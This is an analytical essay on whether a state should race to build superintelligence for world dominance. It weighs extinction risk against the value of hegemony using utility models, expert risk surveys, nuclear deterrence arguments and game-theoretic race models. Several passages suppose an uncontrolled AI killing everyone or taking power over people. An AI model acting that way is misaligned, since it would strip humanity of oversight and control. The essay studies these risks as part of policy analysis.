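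For any γ above 1, the highest possible break-even risk is 1/[1 + 6(γ − 1)], which is 25% when γ is 1.5. γ would have to be below about 1.17 to justify a 50% risk, and below about 1.02 to justify a 90% risk. The value of life matters too, but less. If a year of life were worth three years of consumption instead of six, the limit for a γ of 2 would rise from 14% to 25%.

Log utility has no ceiling, but it rises so slowly that only extraordinary wealth could justify a large risk. A 50% risk requires an h of 2, so utility must rise from 6 to 12. Log c must then be 6, which means consumption must increase about 400-fold. A 90% risk requires an h of 10, so utility must reach 60 and log c must be 54. Consumption must then increase by a factor of e^54, or about 3 × 10²³, which would take 540 years at Jones's 10% growth rate.

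Rich people have the least to gain from such gambles. With a γ of 2, someone who consumes a third of the American average has a utility of 4 and would accept a risk of up to 43% for unlimited consumption. Someone who consumes twice the average has a utility of 6.5 and would accept at most 7%. Jones says that, in general, poorer people would be more willing to gamble with their lives for higher living standards. The states best placed to build advanced AI are among the richest, so more consumption gives them less reason to gamble than almost anyone else.

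The ceilings above assume that consumption would otherwise stand still. In a second model, Jones lets it grow by 2% a year without AI, and the planner either adopts AI at a one-time extinction risk or never does. The largest prize is a "singularity" that gives everyone infinite consumption immediately. For that prize, the highest acceptable risk is 7.1% with a γ of 2 and 2.6% with a γ of 3. These are a half and a third of the static ceilings, because ordinary growth would eventually bring much of the same benefit. Growth of 10% a year would justify risks of 4.9% and 1.9%, not far below the singularity figures. Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that growth of 10% "would be just as good as a singularity".

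If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption has infinite utility, and the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction to get it. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly assume a γ above 1. A defender of the gamble could object that Jones is choosing the utility function to get the conclusion he wants, and a function with an upper bound has philosophical problems of its own. But the objection only helps if the prize is infinite. For large finite prizes, even with log utility, the gamble is worth taking only if consumption rises by the enormous amounts calculated above.

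### Longer lives

Jones finds one large exception to his cautious results. If AI also cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, life expectancy would rise from 100 to 200 years, and people should accept much higher risks. The table's limits for a static economy are derived from his calibration, and the other figures are his own.

| Curvature (γ) | Limit for infinite consumption, static economy | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings a singularity | Singularity and halved death rate |
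|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 94% | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 14% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 7.7% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

The ceiling does not apply to longer life because, as Jones writes, mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Both affect a person's chance of being alive in a given year, so a fall in one can directly offset a rise in the other. With a γ of 2 or 3, most of the acceptable risk comes from lower mortality. In his main calibration, each year further into the future counts for 2% less, with discounting and mortality contributing 1% each. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more and would alone justify an extinction risk of 25%.

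Giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk of extinction if lifespans stay the same, but raises it if AI lengthens them. When Jones sharply reduces discounting, the acceptable risk for a singularity with a γ of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stays the same, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. Part of this increase comes from population growth, since Jones holds the birth rate fixed and fewer people die. But he also gives a simpler example, without discounting, in which the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespan doubles the number alive at any time and justifies a risk of up to 50%.

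Bostrom's case for accepting high risks also rests on longer lives. He finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting even if additional years of life have diminishing value. But longer lives strengthen a state's case for seeking hegemony only to the extent that holding back would mean losing them.

Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same risk either way. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse. If they are right, all his figures for acceptable risk are too high.

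### Later estimates

Growiec and Prettner use the same family of utility functions and get far more extreme results. In their model, an AI takeover of economic decisions raises growth from 1.75% to as much as 30% a year but may cause immediate extinction. With a discount rate of 3%, their planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 45% under log utility, 0.28% with a γ of 1.5, and about 0.001% with a γ of 2. Jones's figure for a γ of 2 and 10% growth is more than 4,000 times theirs.

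The estimates differ mainly because they assume life stops being worth living at different levels of consumption. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence and do not calibrate it to what people pay to avoid dying. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which, with a γ of 2, already gives them 99.998% of the utility that infinite wealth could provide. In Jones's model, life stops being worth living at one seventh of average American consumption, and people at the average have 86% of the maximum utility. His calibration is more plausible, and so is his ceiling of several per cent. Growiec and Prettner's tiny figures mostly show how sensitive the calculation is to where utility is set to zero.

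In their log-utility results, a planner can tolerate a high risk and still care a great deal about avoiding it. The planner would accept a 45% risk if there were no safer option. But to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the same planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, in a world made rich by AI.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) asks a similar question about spending over the next decade. Jones assumes that people will develop AI, and counts only the interests of those now alive. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person. His main case assumes that AI carries a 1% risk of extinction and that γ is 2. It also assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk, and that no amount of spending could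 remove more than half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

The effectiveness of spending is a guess, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different inputs. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the simulations it was zero, usually because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. But a state that values its citizens' lives at the usual rate has a strong reason to try to lower p before deciding whether to accept it.

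The same valuation shows how strong an assumption a high h is. If survival is worth $10 million to each citizen, an h of 10 makes hegemony worth the equivalent of another $90 million each, which for Americans is about a thousand years of GDP per person. The dollar figure is notional, because with a γ of 2 no amount of consumption could provide that much more utility, so the extra utility would have to come from something else.

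### Does power lose its value in the same way?

A leader might value power separately from consumption and add the two values together. If life today is worth 6, an h of 2 requires hegemony to be worth 12. With a γ of 2, consumption can contribute at most 7, so power must contribute at least 5, almost as much as the value of life today. For an h of 10, power must contribute at least 53, nearly nine times that value. No leader has faced this choice, and ordinary behaviour offers little evidence about anyone's preferences on that scale, so the case has to rest on what power would be used for.

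Placing such a high value on hegemony is easiest to defend for someone who wants resources to create more lives rather than enrich existing ones. If every additional happy life is equally good, a second galaxy is worth as much as the first because it could support just as many people. *An Extension for EAs* notes that under total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, gains from a larger population do not diminish as gains from consumption do.

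In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post, the acceptable extinction risk is 52% if AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, compared with 30% in Jones's version with longer lives. Fast enough population growth could justify almost any risk, so the author also tries functions that give each additional person less value. Valuing the logarithm of the population lowers the acceptable risk to 36%, and a more sharply curved function lowers it to 8%. The author chose these functions partly to avoid reckless conclusions, so the lower numbers are not independent evidence that additional people matter less.

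Even if value is exactly proportional to resources, h depends on the share a state would get if it held back, as in Aarne and Petrie's estimate, so a larger universe does not by itself increase h. A state that expects a fifth of all resources under peace, and all of them as hegemon, has an h of 5 and would accept a risk of up to 80%, whether the resources amount to one planet or a billion galaxies.

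A ratio that high also requires the state to place no value on what others do with the remaining resources. If it values others' resources half as much as its own, holding back is worth 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5), or 0.6 of what hegemony is worth. The payoff ratio then falls from 5 to 1.67, and the acceptable risk from 80% to 40%. Proportional value therefore supports a very large gamble only if the state cares very little about anything outside its control.

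The ratio becomes enormous if holding back would confine humanity to Earth permanently. If a galaxy of 100 billion stars were worth 100 billion times as much as our solar system, a state could accept a one-in-100-billion chance of survival to get it. But a decade or even a century of delay would leave almost all of those stars within reach. Anyone making this argument has to explain why a state that waits could never try again.

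Some people who take a long view think that much more than survival is at stake. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that reducing existential risk shouldn't be the sole priority, because people can also substantially influence the long-term future in other ways. If that is right, two futures in which humanity survives could differ greatly in value, and h could be well above 1. It doesn't follow that permanent rule by one state would be the better future, and a leader who assumes so is making a further, controversial judgement about their own government.

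Status seems different from wealth because it depends on rank, and economic growth can make everyone richer without raising everyone's rank. A leader with all the wealth they could use might therefore still want to be first. Additional military power may become more valuable as the total grows. A slightly larger arsenal achieves little while an opponent can still retaliate, but the final step to a decisive strategic advantage could eliminate the opponent's threat.

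A leader could therefore be eager to gamble on the final step without having a high h. The shape of the curve between the survival baseline and hegemony doesn't affect the ratio. Rank also has a maximum, and a superpower that holds back and keeps its position is already near it. To justify a 50% risk for the sake of rank, it would have to value the step from second place to first as much as the step from extinction to second place.

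Security has a limit too, because a state with no enemies left cannot become safer by defeating more of them. Before that point, added security can work like longer life in Jones's model. If a state faces a 1% chance of destruction every year and hegemony would cut this to 0.5%, its expected survival rises from 100 years to 200. If every year is equally good, h is 2 and the state could accept an extinction risk of up to 50%. That is as much risk at once as it would otherwise face over about 69 years. The comparison also treats the end of the state as equal to the end of humanity, although people usually survive the fall of their government.

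For a rich state that expects peace and already has considerable influence, gains in wealth, rank and security are unlikely to justify an h far above 2. Valuing resources in proportion to their amount could raise h further, but few governments show any sign of valuing distant galaxies as they value their own territory.

Individual leaders may differ from their states in risk aversion. Growiec and Prettner suggest that a few people, such as the heads of leading AI companies, could make the decision for everyone, and that their past success in business implies below-average risk aversion. Business success is weak evidence of how someone would treat a gamble with extinction, because an entrepreneur whose company fails can start another, and investors bear much of the loss. Growiec and Prettner also cite research pointing the other way, suggesting that evolution should make people more averse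 to risks that strike everyone at once than to equally large individual risks.

Their model also poses a problem for a leader who wants both wealth and power. They argue that explosive growth requires AI to take over high-level political and military decisions along with the rest of the economy, because slow human decisions would hold growth back. If so, a hegemon would have to give up much of that growth to keep the power that made hegemony attractive.

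## How well can the probabilities be known?

The break-even formula requires values for p, the extinction risk of racing, and w, the chance that a state which races and survives will dominate. Researchers have published many estimates of extinction risk, ranging from zero to near certainty. They have published fewer estimates of the chance of dominance, and rely more on qualitative argument when debating it.

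### What researchers estimate

The most widely used figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). In autumn 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year, about 15% of those they contacted. Most respondents answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The research group AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* lists the results only as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) still used the 2023 answers to represent human experts.

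Newer estimates come from smaller or less representative groups. Growiec and Prettner cite the forecasting site Metaculus, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a Harvard audience's answers. Several researchers also published personal estimates in 2026. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes one from Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds figures from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) reports one from Nikola Jurkovic of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for serious risks.

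| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause it within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | AI causes extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | About 3% |
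| Audience at a Harvard event | Nearly the same as the first question, with "unimpeded" added | Median in the 40–60% range, mean 50.5% |
| Hubinger | Extinction within a decade | Above 10% |
| Irving | Extinction, no period stated | About 50% |
| Jurkovic | Humanity destroyed or disempowered by the end of 2030, without a substantial slowdown | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

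The researchers' answers are inconsistent. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind. Yet people who answered the question about control gave a higher median and mean. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random and the groups were large, so the wording probably caused the difference. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the same risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when the graduates first saw the odds of some unlikely events.

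The averages also don't show how much experts disagree. Kauk calculates that the middle 90% of answers to the first question run from 0% to 70%. He asked 241 language models the same question, and their median answer was 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement adds little evidence about the risk, because the models learned from text that includes published expert polls, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

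Survey results also depend on who takes part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to answer the questions after reading them. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took the viewpoint of people who already believe in existential risk. The bias could also run the other way, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about their field. A separate survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety. The people at the Harvard event had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, which probably explains much of their higher estimate.

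AI experts are not necessarily good at forecasting AI. In 2023, the respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI would be able to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals within 22 years. AI reached that level within about three years, and in October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of new mathematical results by one of its models. Because the respondents misjudged the pace of progress so badly, they may also have misjudged the danger, but this error does not show whether they overestimated or underestimated it.

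Opinion may have changed since then. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35% of respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two surveys' questions differ too much to measure any change, and wanting a slowdown doesn't show what probability someone has in mind.

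### From a survey answer to a decision

None of these figures estimates p as defined in the gamble. Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI is to cause a disaster overall, so each answer combines futures in which states race with futures in which they hold back. A respondent who thinks a race is 50% likely and gives an overall risk of 16% might put the risk at 30% with a race and 2% without one, or at 17% and 15%. If a racer that survives is certain to dominate, hegemony would have to be worth 1.40 times as much as ordinary survival for racing to break even in the first case, but only 1.02 times as much in the second. Jurkovic and Williams come closer to p because they specify that nobody slows down, but they don't say what the risk would be if one state held back alone.

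The question also combines extinction with disempowerment. If people survive under the permanent control of machines, that outcome should count toward l, the value of surviving without dominance, unless the state considers it as bad as death. Counting every such future as extinction makes p too high.

A leader who uses the survey anyway should base the expected-utility calculation on the mean rather than the median, because even a small chance that the pessimists are right adds to the risk in proportion to that chance. If dominance is certain and waiting is safe, the mean of 16.2% requires an h of 1.19, while the median of 5% would require only 1.05. The leader should average the probabilities before calculating the required h. If a 1% risk and a 99% risk are equally plausible, the overall risk is 50% and h must be 2. Averaging the h values for the two risks, 1.01 and 100, would give about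 50, which is far too high.

Such rough numbers can still settle some cases. A leader who was sure of dominance and had an h of 10 would accept a risk of up to 90%, and very few of the researchers put the danger that high. With an h of 1.01, the limit would be only 1%, which is below the median. The survey is least helpful when h is 1.1, because the limit is then 9%, between the median and the mean.

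Shendruk objects to using such figures at all, because they have no data behind them and make personal opinion look scientific. She is right that they are unlike the accident rates an insurer uses. But a state's choice implies an estimate even if the state declines to give one. If its h is 2 and it races for certain dominance, it is acting as though the risk is below 50%.

### Could the winner really dominate?

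Permanent dominance would require control over states that have nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to provide that control. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet even the United States cannot safely invade it. Fearon concludes that a country made enormously rich by AI would face the same obstacle, because a nuclear-armed enemy could still destroy its cities.

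To remove the obstacle, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work on the first attempt, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If a plan had a thousand independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, it would succeed only about 37% of the time. The defender could make a first strike even harder by adding decoys, moving weapons at random and disconnecting command systems from outside networks.

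A perfect missile shield would not be enough either. Fearon points out that a rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country or send underwater drones into its ports. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop.

He also doubts that a superior power could win by threats alone. Like Powell, he sees a nuclear crisis as a contest over who will accept more risk. A weaker state can therefore outlast a stronger one if it cares more about what is at stake, and few things matter more to a government than its own survival.

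The most serious reply is that rivals might not have time for all these countermeasures. People who expect AI to compress decades of research into months think rivals could not adapt quickly enough. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against a rival that left its forces unchanged, but argues that new weapons would still have to be built in factories, and that militaries would have to train and organise to use them, which gives rivals time to respond. This is persuasive for drones and missile interceptors, but less so for a cyberattack, because it doesn't depend on factory production.

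Others may reply that a superintelligence would find methods nobody has thought of. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a rival's leaders, though he considers this fanciful. He argues that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, the sensible policy would be to destroy the technology everywhere rather than race for it, because no safeguard would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with such power.

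Fearon's argument applies only to states with secure nuclear forces, so an AI power might still dominate everyone else. That would fall short of hegemony but could still be valuable. In the same volume, the political scientist Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that a state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent might feel compelled to strike first. If Fearon is right and leaders don't believe him, racing will raise the risk of nuclear war without making dominance more likely.

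### Could the leader stay far enough ahead?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a different doubt, that dominance might depend on the size of the lead. Advocates of racing often imagine a threshold at which AI gives its owner control over anyone with a weaker system. But if AI advanced through numbered levels, a state at level 30 might be able to overpower a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Being first would then be of little use unless the winner could also get far ahead.

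They give several reasons why that would be difficult. Adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, so catching up may be easier than pushing forward. A rival can train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model, or steal that model. Observers generally put AI companies' cybersecurity at level two or three on a five-level scale, and only level five would stop a determined effort by a well-resourced state. A rival that feared permanent defeat could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

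An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems, might overcome these obstacles. Better algorithms could allow the leader to advance without more chips, and AI could strengthen the leader's cyberdefences. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that their case is inconclusive, but answer that such rapid progress would also make it more likely that no government remained in control of the leading systems.

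That answer affects p and w differently. The risk that an uncontrolled AI kills everyone raises p but leaves w unchanged, because w is the chance of dominance *given* that people survive. The risk that an AI takes power but lets people live lowers w. Both risks weaken the case for racing, but they don't show that a state that survived an intelligence explosion would probably fail to dominate.

Katzke and Futerman add that the state itself might not win. The few people in control of a superintelligence would have as great an advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier. Citizens who want their democracy to lead the world should therefore count only the cases in which it remains a democracy, which lowers their w further.

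Lowering w has a large effect. Suppose that holding back is safe (q = 0) and that a state which races, survives and fails to dominate is no worse off than if it had held back (l = 1). The full condition for racing then simplifies to

h > 1 + [p/(1 − p)]/w.

At a 50% extinction risk, the required h is 1 + 1/w, where w is the chance of dominance. Lowering that chance from certainty to one in ten raises the required h from 2 to 11.

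| Extinction risk of racing (p) | h needed if w = 1 | h needed if w = 0.5 | h needed if w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.53 |
| 16.2% | 1.19 | 1.39 | 2.93 |
| 50% | 2 | 3 | 11 |

The assumption that losing does no harm tilts these figures in favor of racing. If l were 0.3, the last entry would rise from 11 to 17.3. A leader who is unsure whether w is 1 or 0.1 therefore faces at least as much uncertainty as one who can't tell a 5% extinction risk from a 50% one.

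### Why the inputs move together

Each calculation so far has changed one input and kept the others fixed. But if Katzke and Futerman are right, p and w are linked through the rapid leap in capabilities that dominance would require. Such a leap would leave little time to develop control methods, and those that worked on weaker systems might fail on much stronger ones. The makers of a superintelligence would probably also design it to pursue goals without supervision, since much of its military value would come from its ability to act on its own.

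Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They claim only that it is more likely if AI can deliver a decisive advantage than if it can't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a counterargument that researchers may need more capable systems to learn how to control them, and that those systems could help with the research. This could weaken or even reverse the link between decisive advantage and loss of control. But researchers would need that help before dangerous systems were built, and a race shortens the time available.

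If the extinction risk and the value of winning are linked, multiplying their averages gives the wrong expected value. Imagine two equally likely worlds. In the first, AI is weak, racing carries an extinction risk of 0.1, and the winner gains a modest lead worth 1.1 times as much as ordinary survival. In the second, AI is strong, the risk is 0.9, and the winner gains hegemony worth 10 times as much as ordinary survival. The average risk is 0.5, which leaves a 0.5 chance of survival, and the average prize is 5.55. Multiplying these makes racing appear to be worth about 2.8, compared with 1 for holding back.

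The adviser should calculate the value of racing in each world before averaging. With weak AI, it is 0.9 × 1.1, or 0.99. With strong AI, it is 0.1 × 10, or 1. The average is 0.995, slightly less than the value of holding back. Racing isn't better than holding back in either world, but the first method made it look almost three times as good because it combined the high chance of survival in the weak-AI world with the large prize in the strong-AI world.

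The same result follows from looking only at the survivors. Strong AI is 50% likely before the race, but most of the futures that contain it end in extinction, so AI is strong in only 10% of the futures that people survive. The expected prize for a surviving racer is therefore (0.9 × 1.1) + (0.1 × 10), or 1.99, and multiplying this by the 50% chance of survival again gives 0.995. Even if a leader thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can deliver dominance, w may be much lower, because it is the chance of dominance among only the futures that people survive.

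Racing can still be the better choice when the inputs are correlated. If the extinction risk with strong AI were 0.85 instead of 0.9, racing would be worth 1.5 in that world and about 1.25 on average, enough to favor it. But the adviser's method would still overstate its value, putting it at about 2.9.

### The most optimistic actor moves first

If any one government can start the race alone, governments' mistakes in estimating p don't cancel out, because the government that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to start it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It applies when several actors can each take a risky step on everyone's behalf.

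Suppose the true extinction risk is 50% and five states estimate it independently. Their errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Each state has an h of 1.43 and is certain it will dominate if it survives, so it will race if its estimate is below 30%. Each has a 16% chance of estimating that low, but the chance that at least one of the five does is 58%. With ten states, it is 82%. The lowest of five estimates will be about 27% on average, even though the estimates are unbiased.

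A government that overestimates its chance of dominance, or the benefits of ruling the world, will also move earlier than the others. The states that race are therefore likely to have made several errors that all favor racing.

The example probably exaggerates the problem for AI. Few states could build a superintelligence, and their advisers read many of the same papers, so their errors would be similar. When every state makes the same mistake, adding more states doesn't make a reckless decision much more likely, but no state is in a position to notice the mistake.

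A leader who wants to race while others with the same evidence hold back should ask what they may have noticed, and should probably raise its own estimate of the risk. How much depends on why they are waiting. If rivals hold back because they lack chips or have little interest in dominance, their restraint is not evidence about p. Restraint by a rival that could race and would like to win is much better evidence.

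### The limit attributed to Arthur Compton

Leaders could also guard against wishful estimates by deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable. According to a well-known story, the Manhattan Project did this when its physicists considered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the early theoretical work on the bomb, supposedly set the limit at three in a million.

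The figure comes from a March 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. In her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated risk turned out slightly lower. Katzke and Futerman cite the article for Compton's remark that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, but they do not repeat the number.

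The three-in-a-million figure is poor evidence of what the physicists calculated. Buck published it 17 years after they first discussed the problem, and it is her report of what Compton said. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the calculations, rejected the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1976. He wrote that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was impossible. Compton's demand for near certainty is better documented. He wrote in his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), that the bombs must never be made unless the physicists reached a firm conclusion that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea.

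If the figure did represent his limit, a break-even risk of three in a million would imply an extremely low h, about 1.000003 in the simplest case. Compton was comparing the risk with Nazi rule, and advocates of racing usually argue that such a bad alternative justifies more danger. His limit would mean that victory was better than Nazi rule by only about three millionths of the difference between Nazi rule and extinction. The 2% risk that Aaronson would accept from AI is more than 6,000 times Compton's supposed limit.

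A limit that low is also hard to verify, because the calculation itself could be wrong. Suppose there was one chance in a thousand that the physicists had made a serious mistake, and a 1% chance of ignition if they had. The risk from that alone would be ten in a million, more than three times the limit. American weapons designers made a serious mistake in 1954, when they expected a yield of about 6 megatons from the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the bomb's ingredients.

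Physicists in the 1940s could at least compare the energy a burning atmosphere would produce with the energy it would lose. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for a superintelligence, so a government that adopted Compton's limit today could not show that it had met the limit.

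## What if a rival will build it anyway?

Any limit on acceptable risk, whether three in a million or 50%, depends on the assumption that a state escapes the danger by refusing the gamble. But if a rival builds a superintelligence anyway and loses control of it, the people of the state that held back die too. If the rival keeps control, they live under the rival's rule.

If holding back brings peace, a leader who rates extinction at 0, subordination at 11, peace at 100 and hegemony at 110 should refuse any extinction risk above 9%. Suppose instead that a rival is certain to build the technology, that the extinction risk is p whoever finishes first, and that racing gives the leader an even chance of finishing first. Holding back is then worth 11(1 − p), and racing is worth 60.5(1 − p), where 60.5 is the average of 110 and 11. Racing is better at every risk short of certain extinction, because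 raising p reduces both values in the same proportion.

In the general notation, holding back now carries the same risk as racing (q = p), and the survival baseline is life under the rival. A state that loses the race gets the same life, so l is 1. The full condition for racing reduces to h > 1, so hegemony only has to be better than subordination. Advocates who say "if we don't build it, they will" still need to show that the rival will build the technology whatever their own state does, and that the rival's version would be at least as dangerous.

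### Tan's race to deploy

Tan turns this reasoning into a formal model. Two states are close to having AGI. The state that deploys it first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Payoffs start from a status quo worth zero, with a gain of W from success and a loss of D from disaster. Deployment costs the leader I. With probability 1 − p, the AGI stays under control and the follower receives a share f of its value. With probability p, it causes a global disaster that costs each state D. The payoffs are:

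Leader: (1 − f)(1 − p)W − pD − I

Follower: f(1 − p)W − pD

Tan writes the follower's share as S and the chance of a safe deployment, 1 − p, as π.

The expected loss from disaster, pD, is the same for both states because a disaster would also harm a state that stayed out. The loss therefore cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better once W exceeds the preemption threshold, I/[(1 − 2f)(1 − p)], which does not depend on D.

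A state that could keep the status quo would instead compare the leader's payoff with zero. Deployment is then worthwhile only if W exceeds the survival threshold, (I + pD)/[(1 − f)(1 − p)], which rises with D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A state in this region expects to lose by deploying, but to lose more if its rival deploys first.

The table shows the thresholds when the follower gets nothing (f = 0), the risk is 50% and deployment costs 1. The last two columns give the payoffs for a prize worth 5.

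| Cost of disaster (D) | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 12 | −3.5 | −5 |
| 100 | 2 | 102 | −48.5 | −50 |

The leader's payoff is 1.5 higher than the follower's in every row. Making the disaster ten times worse doesn't change the choice or the margin. It only widens the range of prizes that lead states to deploy at an expected loss.

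Because of an algebraic mistake, Tan's printed condition for the suicide region to exist includes the value of the prize, which should have cancelled out. The region exists when the preemption threshold is below the survival threshold, which requires D > fI/[(1 − 2f)p], or D > SI/[(1 − 2S)(1 − π)] in Tan's symbols. If the follower gets nothing, any disaster with a positive cost creates the region. If the follower gets a quarter of the prize and the other figures are unchanged, D only has to exceed 1. Tan's main conclusion therefore still holds. The paper also reverses a sign in measuring the region's width, which should be the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold.

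Tan's summary that "higher catastrophic risk does not deter the race" is true of the size of a disaster but not of its probability. With a deployment cost of 1 and no share for the follower, the preemption threshold is 2 at a 50% risk of disaster, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. The threshold rises because a likelier disaster makes the leader less likely to collect the prize that has to cover the cost of deployment. This does little to deter a state that expects to rule the world, since the cost would be tiny compared with the prize.

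Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state can usually survive by not attacking. In Tan's nuclear version, waiting preserves the status quo, worth zero, and a failed first strike brings retaliation, a loss of D. With the same numbers, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds the survival thresholds from the table, which are 12 when D is 10 and 102 when D is 100. A worse nuclear war makes a first strike less attractive because the state can avoid that war by not attacking, an option Tan's follower doesn't have.

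### When one side is safer

The loss from disaster, D, cancels out only if both states' systems are equally dangerous. If a state puts the risk from its own AI at p and from its rival's at r, leading brings an additional benefit of D(r − p), which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If the follower gets nothing, the preemption threshold becomes [I − D(r − p)]/(1 − p).

A small difference in safety can outweigh the other factors. With a p of 50%, an r of 60% and a D of 10, the threshold falls from 2 to 0, so the state would deploy an AGI that was worthless to it just to stop the rival from deploying a more dangerous one. If D is 100, the threshold is −18. The states that most fear disaster therefore have the strongest reason to hurry, if they trust themselves more than their rivals. Tan connects this to the unilateralist's curse, because the state that moves first may be the one that most overrates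 its own safety.

The same formula gives the opposite result for a state that considers its rival more careful, because a worse disaster does deter that state. If the rival's risk is 40%, the threshold rises to 4 when D is 10 and to 22 when D is 100. The size of the disaster is irrelevant only when the two risks are exactly equal, so the result is much narrower than Tan's summary suggests.

Few competitors admit that a rival is safer. Tan interprets statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as each claiming that his own company would develop AGI more responsibly than others would. These claims cannot all be true, because the three men run competing companies.

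Competition can increase the danger even when both states are equally careful, because a rival with nobody to beat might spend longer on safety. If the rival's risk would be 40% without competition but a race would raise the winner's risk to 50%, entering the race adds ten percentage points to everyone's chance of death. A state considering the race should therefore compare the risk if it joins with the risk if it stays out, even if its engineers are as good as the rival's.

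### Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

People who consider the race inescapable often call it a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both stay silent. Promising to stay silent doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

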